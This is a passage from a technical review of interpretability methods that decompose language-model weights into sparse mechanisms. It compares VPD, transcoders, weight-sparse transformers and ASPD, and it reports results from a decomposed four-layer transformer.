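In the sparse models, the share that passes rises to about a quarter among the weights with the largest effects. Since a rule can't apply everywhere, a weight that passes must matter mainly on a limited set of inputs. So some individual weights in these models behave like sparse mechanisms. The 85–90% of weights that don't pass may have roles too complicated for a short rule, effects too small to measure, or no consistent role.

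Sparse connections may not require a new model. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) approximate each weight matrix of an existing model as a product AB, where A and B have a limited number of non-zero entries. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a rank-one piece that reads from a few positions and writes to a few others. They choose the entries to reproduce the matrix's output on sample text, using less than 1% of the data that their transcoder and VPD baselines needed. For the same effect on a set of tasks, the resulting circuits had fewer connections than the baselines' circuits. This held in models as large as Qwen3.5-27B, although they replaced only one matrix in that model.

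This method is close to parameter decomposition because the pieces sum approximately to the original matrix, but it limits how many positions each piece touches, not how many pieces an input needs. When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 Small, they also had to retrain the non-zero entries on next-token prediction. This retraining did not constrain the sum to stay close to the original weights.

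### Which of these make mechanisms sparse

| Method | What it makes sparse | Must the parts sum to the original weights? | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end dictionaries | Latents active on an input, selected by their effect on the output | No | Existing |
| Jacobian sparse autoencoders | Connections between the latents active on an input | No | Existing |
| Sparsely connected transcoders | Connections between latents, fixed for all inputs | No | Existing |
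| Sparse mixtures of linear transforms | Linear maps active on an input | No | Existing |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Non-zero weights, fixed for all inputs | There are no earlier weights to match | New |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | Non-zero entries in two factors of each matrix | Approximately, before any retraining | Existing |
| APD, SPD and VPD | Parts of the weights that an input needs | Yes | Existing |

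Mechanisms are sparse if the network needs only a few parts of its weights to process each input. By that definition, end-to-end dictionaries are still a method for finding sparse features rather than sparse mechanisms, although the features are selected by a causal test. Jacobian autoencoders make the connections between features sparse. Each connection can run through every neuron of the MLP, so many connections may depend on the same weights.

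A MOLT has sparse mechanisms, but they belong to the replacement, not the original network. It is still the closest of the dictionary-style methods because its parts are operations and can have high rank.

Weight-sparse transformers are harder to classify. Their individual weights are faithful parts by construction, because together they make up the whole network. But training limits how many weights are nonzero, not how many each input uses, so a network with very few weights could still use all of them on every token. The limit on activations helps somewhat, because a weight that reads from a zero activation contributes nothing. Gao and colleagues suggest going further by dividing the model into experts and running only a few on each input, which would make its mechanisms sparse by design. They think this could allow more weights without the model falling back on computation in superposition.

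Having few non-zero weights is also different from having low rank. A 768-by-768 identity matrix is very sparse, with 768 non-zero entries out of 589,824, but SPD needs 768 rank-one pieces to describe it. A single rank-one piece can have all 589,824 entries non-zero. Unlike rank, weight sparsity depends on which neurons and channels the network uses as its axes.

Researchers from three dictionary-learning groups, at Bristol, Anthropic and OpenAI, moved towards sparse computation within a year, for overlapping reasons. Farnik compares a latent with thousands of inputs to a Python function with thousands of arguments, which nobody could follow even if each argument were clear. Lindsey and colleagues wanted to avoid the lookup tables, and Gao and colleagues worried that circuits built from latents reflect the chosen abstraction as well as the model. Their shift supports the criticism that sparse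 activations alone don't explain a computation. It is weaker support for decomposing weights, since none of the groups chose to do that and they knew of one another's work.

An experiment with a known answer also supports targeting the computation. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) describes a model whose MLPs use only a few neurons for each input, so researchers know which units a dictionary should find. Transcoders did better than autoencoders on every measure in every configuration tested, even though an autoencoder could in principle represent those units exactly and has an easier task, since it is given the output it has to reconstruct.

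It is unclear how much a sparse description needs beyond the model's own neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of existing language models are as sparse a basis for tracing circuits as sparse autoencoders are. A new method therefore has to improve on both neurons and sparse autoencoders before its sparsity counts as evidence that it has found the model's mechanisms.

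## Evidence from a decomposed language model

The largest test of VPD so far is Bushnaq and colleagues' 2026 decomposition of a language model. The model is a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, trained on the Pile, a public collection of text. VPD decomposed the 24 weight matrices in the model's attention and MLP layers, which contain about 28 million weights. It left out the matrices that turn tokens into activations and activations back into tokens.

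### How much of the network each token needs

VPD started with 38,912 subcomponents. At the end of training, 9,972 were still in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them (2.1%) at each position in a text.

| Layer | Subcomponents in use | Needed per position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| 2 | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |

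The percentage depends partly on how long the list is, so Bushnaq and colleagues recommend comparing the number of pieces with the total rank of the original matrices. Each of the 24 matrices can have a rank of up to 768, for a total of 18,432. The 205 rank-one pieces are 1.1% of that total and contain at most 0.8 million numbers.

The penalty on causal importance accounts for some of this sparsity. With the published settings, marking a subcomponent as needed at a position adds about 0.001 to the loss there, for a subcomponent needed at 1% of positions. Training therefore marks it only where doing so reduces the KL divergence from the original model's output by at least about 0.001. A larger penalty would give a number below 205.

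At the end of training, the average divergence was still 0.24 under random masks and 0.57 under adversarial ones. Leaving out a subcomponent adds less than 0.001 to the divergence, so if these effects are roughly additive, removing the error would take several hundred more subcomponents at each position.

The count would be better evidence about the network if it stayed near 205 over a wide range of smaller penalties. If a network divides clearly into needed and unneeded parts, lowering the penalty should reduce the error without adding many subcomponents. If the count rose steadily, 205 would reflect little more than the chosen penalty. The main results use only one penalty setting, so they don't distinguish these cases. The capacity experiment described earlier does show that the count doesn't simply grow with the length of the list.

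### What the reduced network loses

Bushnaq and colleagues measured how well the model predicts text when it runs on masked subcomponents. A prediction loss of 2.71 corresponds to a typical probability of 6.7% for the correct next token. All the masked versions below also leave out Δ, the small remainder that the subcomponents don't cover.

| Weights used | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token | Training compute recovered |
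|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 6.7% | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 6.6% | 82.4% |
| Unneeded ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 5.8% | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 5.3% | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 5.2% | 11.3% |
| Each at a strength equal to its importance | 2.99 | 5.0% | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 4.9% | 8.0% |

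To calculate the last column, the researchers found the point in the original model's training when it had the same loss, and recorded how much of the total compute it had used by then. With only the needed subcomponents, the network predicts about as well as the original did 12% of the way through training. This measure is harsh on small increases in loss, because a model improves slowly late in training. An increase of only 0.01 is equivalent to going back to the point where the original had used 82% of its compute.

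*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* reported 10% on the same measure after replacing one layer's activations in GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million latents. VPD reaches similar figures while reducing every attention and MLP matrix at once. However, Bushnaq and colleagues note that the comparison assumes the two original models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

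The third and fourth rows show that the subcomponents VPD marks as unneeded still improve the model's predictions when taken together. Random masks leave these subcomponents at half strength on average and raise the loss by 0.13. Removing them completely raises it by 0.23.

The importance function may also slightly inflate some of these results. It can attend to later positions in the text, including the token to be predicted, so its masks could in principle reveal information about that token. Training does not directly reward this, because the target is the original model's output and not the correct token.

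### Searching for harmful masks

A network can predict well under random masks and still depend on parts that VPD marked as unneeded. To test for this, Bushnaq and colleagues ran the adversary for longer than in training and measured the KL divergence between the original and masked outputs. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of search, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the masked network is far worse than that, so it must give almost no probability to tokens to which the original gives high probability.

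The adversary had to use the same settings for all 128 texts in the batch, so the failure is harder to dismiss as noise. A long enough search might still fit the noise in 128 texts, though.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a decomposition should survive an unlimited search, since idle circuits always add a little noise. But they accept that their current decomposition is less robust than they would like, and suspect that better search methods during training could improve it substantially.

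Researchers who only delete a few subcomponents and check the result may never encounter failures that take 160 steps to find. Combining explanations of many single inputs into an account of the whole model requires a more robust decomposition, and Bushnaq and colleagues say it is unclear whether theirs is robust enough.

### Comparison with transcoders

Bushnaq and colleagues trained per-layer and cross-layer transcoders on the same model, replaced all four MLPs at once, and compared the increase in prediction loss at different levels of sparsity. Latents and subcomponents are different kinds of object, so they counted active parts in three ways. The simplest counts active latents in each transcoder, or active subcomponents in each matrix. The second adjusts for cross-layer latents writing to several layers and VPD splitting each MLP into two matrices. The third counts the numbers inside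 the active parts. This is the least favourable count for VPD, because each rank-one subcomponent in an MLP takes 3,840 numbers, compared with 1,536 for a per-layer latent's encoder and decoder directions.

VPD increased the loss less than the transcoders did at a given sparsity on all three counts. But the transcoders were trained to reproduce each layer's activations, while VPD was trained to reproduce the model's final output, which is much closer to what the test measures.

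The researchers then trained transcoders on the final output as well. Each transcoder can receive either the activation from the original model or the altered activation that results from replacing the earlier layers. The table shows the increase in loss for both choices.

| Decomposition | Tested on original activations | Tested on altered activations |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders trained on original activations | As low as 0.18 | 2.9–3.5 |
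| Transcoders trained on altered activations | 1.6–2.2 | As low as 0.32 |
| VPD | 0.32–0.42 | 0.32–0.42 |

VPD's general advantage disappears here. The best transcoders outperform it in the setting they were trained for, but fail badly in the other. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that a transcoder trained on altered activations learns to compensate for the errors of the transcoders before it, so it no longer just approximates one MLP. VPD is not specialised to one setting in this way, partly because its training covers many combinations of masked matrices.

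Transcoders trained one layer at a time were the least brittle. They raised the loss by only 0.13–0.19 when they replaced a single MLP, and by 0.56–0.99 when they replaced all four.

Two details complicate the comparison. VPD was trained on about 13 billion tokens and the transcoders on 500 million, and it is unclear how much the transcoders would have improved with more data. VPD's increases in this test are also larger than the earlier whole-model result of 0.23 at the same cut-off, even though this test replaces only the MLPs. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

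The researchers used intruder detection to compare how easy the parts are to interpret. A language model sees several texts on which a part is active and one on which it isn't, and has to find the odd one out. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. If VPD's subcomponents count as active only when their importance is above 0.1, they score about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, and better than those trained on the final output. Without this cut-off, the subcomponents score much lower. Bushnaq and colleagues consider the cut-off reasonable because discarding the weaker importances raises the prediction loss by only 0.01.

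### Attention to the previous token

VPD applies to attention in the same way as to MLPs. Researchers usually study attention one head at a time, although several heads may share a computation. In the decomposed model, which has six heads in each layer, most subcomponents of the attention matrices have sizeable weights in more than one head.

An attention head compares its query at the current position with the key at each position so far, and converts the resulting scores into shares of attention that add up to 1. If x is the activation at the current position and y the activation at an earlier one, the score in head h is proportional to

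Σ (v_q·x) (u_q·R u_k) (v_k·y)

The sum runs over every pair of a query subcomponent q and a key subcomponent k. Each v is the direction its subcomponent reads, and u_q and u_k are head h's parts of the output directions. R is a rotation that depends on the distance between the two positions, so the same pair can add a lot to the score for a nearby token and little for a distant one. Layer 1, the second of the four, has 15 query and 48 key subcomponents in use, giving 720 pairs.

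One head in this layer gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several others attend to it too. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this to the query subcomponent and the key subcomponent with the largest weights in the layer. In most of the heads, this pair raises the attention score strongly at short distances and adds little to it, or lowers it, at long ones. Removing the query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. This is good evidence for a single mechanism spread over several heads, which a head-by-head analysis would have split up.

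The query subcomponent is also causally important on 96.7% of tokens, and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. Their density is better evidence about the network than the sparsity of the others, because VPD's penalties push every subcomponent's importance down. With the frequency penalty, each use of a near-constant subcomponent is penalized about 60% more than each use of one needed on 1% of tokens. These two stayed dense despite the penalties, so the model probably does need them on nearly every token.

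Sparsity helps little in working out what such subcomponents do, because they are important on nearly every text. The researchers learned their role from how the score changes with distance. The same query subcomponent also works with a second key subcomponent, which is important on 16% of tokens, mainly punctuation, brackets and line breaks. Together they direct attention to the last boundary in the text. The always-active query is therefore part of at least two behaviours, and minimality can't divide it between them because both occur at almost every position.

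Attention can also make a computation depend on more than the query's response. Another query subcomponent in this layer responds to most forms of "to be" and to similar verbs such as "seem", but it is usually causally important only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. Its direction matches the keys of those preceding words, and without a matching key it has little effect on attention. The match is crude, so the verb sometimes attends to an unrelated "it" from an earlier sentence.

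In layer 3, a near-constant subcomponent of the attention output seems to work like a bias. Removing it destroyed the prediction the researchers were studying, probably because later parts of the model need it to keep activations at their usual size. So a near-constant mechanism can be essential without representing anything specific about the text. A circuit that researchers care about may also run on most tokens, in which case a search for sparse mechanisms has no special advantage in finding it.

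### Six subcomponents or 150

On average, 205 subcomponents are enough to reproduce the model's full output at a position. To explain a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and trained new importances for one prompt. In "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost".

The first step was to look for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicts "her" when everything else is off. This left six subcomponents in two pathways. One pathway carries information from "princess" through the attention in layer 3 and makes female pronouns more likely. The other responds to the verb "lost" and makes pronouns that can follow it more likely.

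They then repeated the search with random and adversarial masks, and 150 subcomponents remained. The table shows the probability of "her" for each set.

| Treatment of the other subcomponents | Set of six | Set of 150 |
|---|---|---|
| All off | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| At random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| At adversarial strengths | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

The model must need more than the six subcomponents to suppress competing outputs, because the other subcomponents can easily overturn the prediction. The six look like a complete explanation in the first two rows, and they even work when "lady" replaces "princess". Even the larger set doesn't behave like the original model. The search selected for a high probability of "her" instead of the model's own 0.586, so its objective didn't favor keeping subcomponents that support other words.

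The corresponding prompt about a prince needed 160 subcomponents, including 95 of the 150 from the other prompt at the same positions. This overlap is encouraging because similar predictions should use similar mechanisms. Still, the researchers interpreted only the strongest pathways in these sets. Even in a four-layer model, a computation that uses a small percentage of the network can be too large for a person to follow.

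### Editing the model by hand

If a subcomponent is a real mechanism, changing it should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a subcomponent in the second MLP matrix of layer 2 that is active on the first character of emoticons, such as the colon in ":)". It has little or no activity on the same character elsewhere. They kept the direction v that it reads and replaced the direction u that it writes:

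W′ = W − uvᵀ + wvᵀ

The new direction w raises the probability of the letter "o", so the model turns every emoticon into a surprised face. w points away from the output direction for "o" because vᵀx is negative on emoticons, and multiplying w by a negative number reverses its direction.

The edit worked without any training. The researchers compared it with LoRA adapters, which are low-rank changes to a matrix, trained to make the same edit while leaving other predictions alone. An adapter trained on ten examples disturbed other predictions less than the hand edit did in the text around emoticons, but more across the whole dataset. One trained on 947 examples did better than the hand edit on both measures. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* says the hand edit's side effects are about as low as those of fine-tuning, but acknowledges that a performance gap remains.

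Bushnaq and colleagues say they picked this task because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents devoted only to emoticons. The result is good evidence that v separates emoticons from other uses of the same characters. It is weaker evidence for the decomposition as a whole, since a direction from another method, such as a classifier trained on emoticons, might have allowed the same edit.

### Earlier and larger models

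Before VPD, *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* applied SPD to attention. It first tested SPD on a small transformer that had to find an earlier marker in a sequence and copy the token after it. SPD recovered the expected two steps. It found one subcomponent in each query and key matrix. It found 11 in the matrix that carries the copied token's identity, because that matrix has to distinguish 128 possible tokens.

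The paper then decomposed GPT-2 Small on just two sentences, one stating that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf. SPD found 96 active subcomponents. Three in the first MLP were specific to the athletes' names, two for Bryant and one for Woods. Suppressing their directions in the original model made it much less likely to predict the correct sport, with little effect on unrelated examples. The model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

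The researchers suggest that some facts may originate as early as the first MLP. But suppressing a subcomponent that only helps the model recognise the name "Bryant" would also make "basketball" less likely. Two sentences are also too few to show that a subcomponent is rarely needed, and they leave most of the model's weights unexplained. The researchers note that training can use those spare weights to build a new computation. To discourage this, they replaced only a random selection of the decomposed layers at a time.

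Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, moved to larger models but decomposed only one matrix in each. Their method, ASPD, combines a sparse dictionary with a set of rank-one weight pieces. Each latent switches one piece on or off, and the method is trained to reconstruct both the activations and the output of the chosen matrix. Cao and colleagues argue that this local target gives a clearer training signal than VPD's, which must pass back through all the later layers.

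They compared the two methods on a matrix in the middle of Gemma 2 2B. In their version of intruder detection, ASPD scored 0.62 and VPD scored 0.20, exactly the chance level. The tokens on which VPD's components were active also overlapped much more, by 0.44 on average against 0.03 for ASPD. Adding ASPD's local target to VPD improved VPD's scores, but ASPD still did better. ASPD also clearly outperformed VPD on the larger Qwen-3-8B.

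This is a serious concern for scaling VPD, but it doesn't show that ASPD finds better mechanisms. ASPD doesn't require its pieces to sum to the original weights, or the output to be preserved when any combination of unneeded pieces is removed. Cao and colleagues tried VPD's losses for these properties, found mixed or negative effects, and left them out. Without these constraints, ASPD could split one operation into many specific pieces, as a transcoder can, and still do well at intruder detection. Cao and colleagues treat transcoders as a special case of their approach.

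VPD's score may also partly reflect how Cao and colleagues ran it. They count a component as active whenever its importance is above zero, and low importances greatly reduced VPD's scores in the original study too. Bushnaq and colleagues advise tuning the learning rates and the importance penalty extensively for each new model. They trained on about 13 billion tokens to decompose a 67-million-parameter model, while Cao and colleagues used 2 billion tokens for each matrix.
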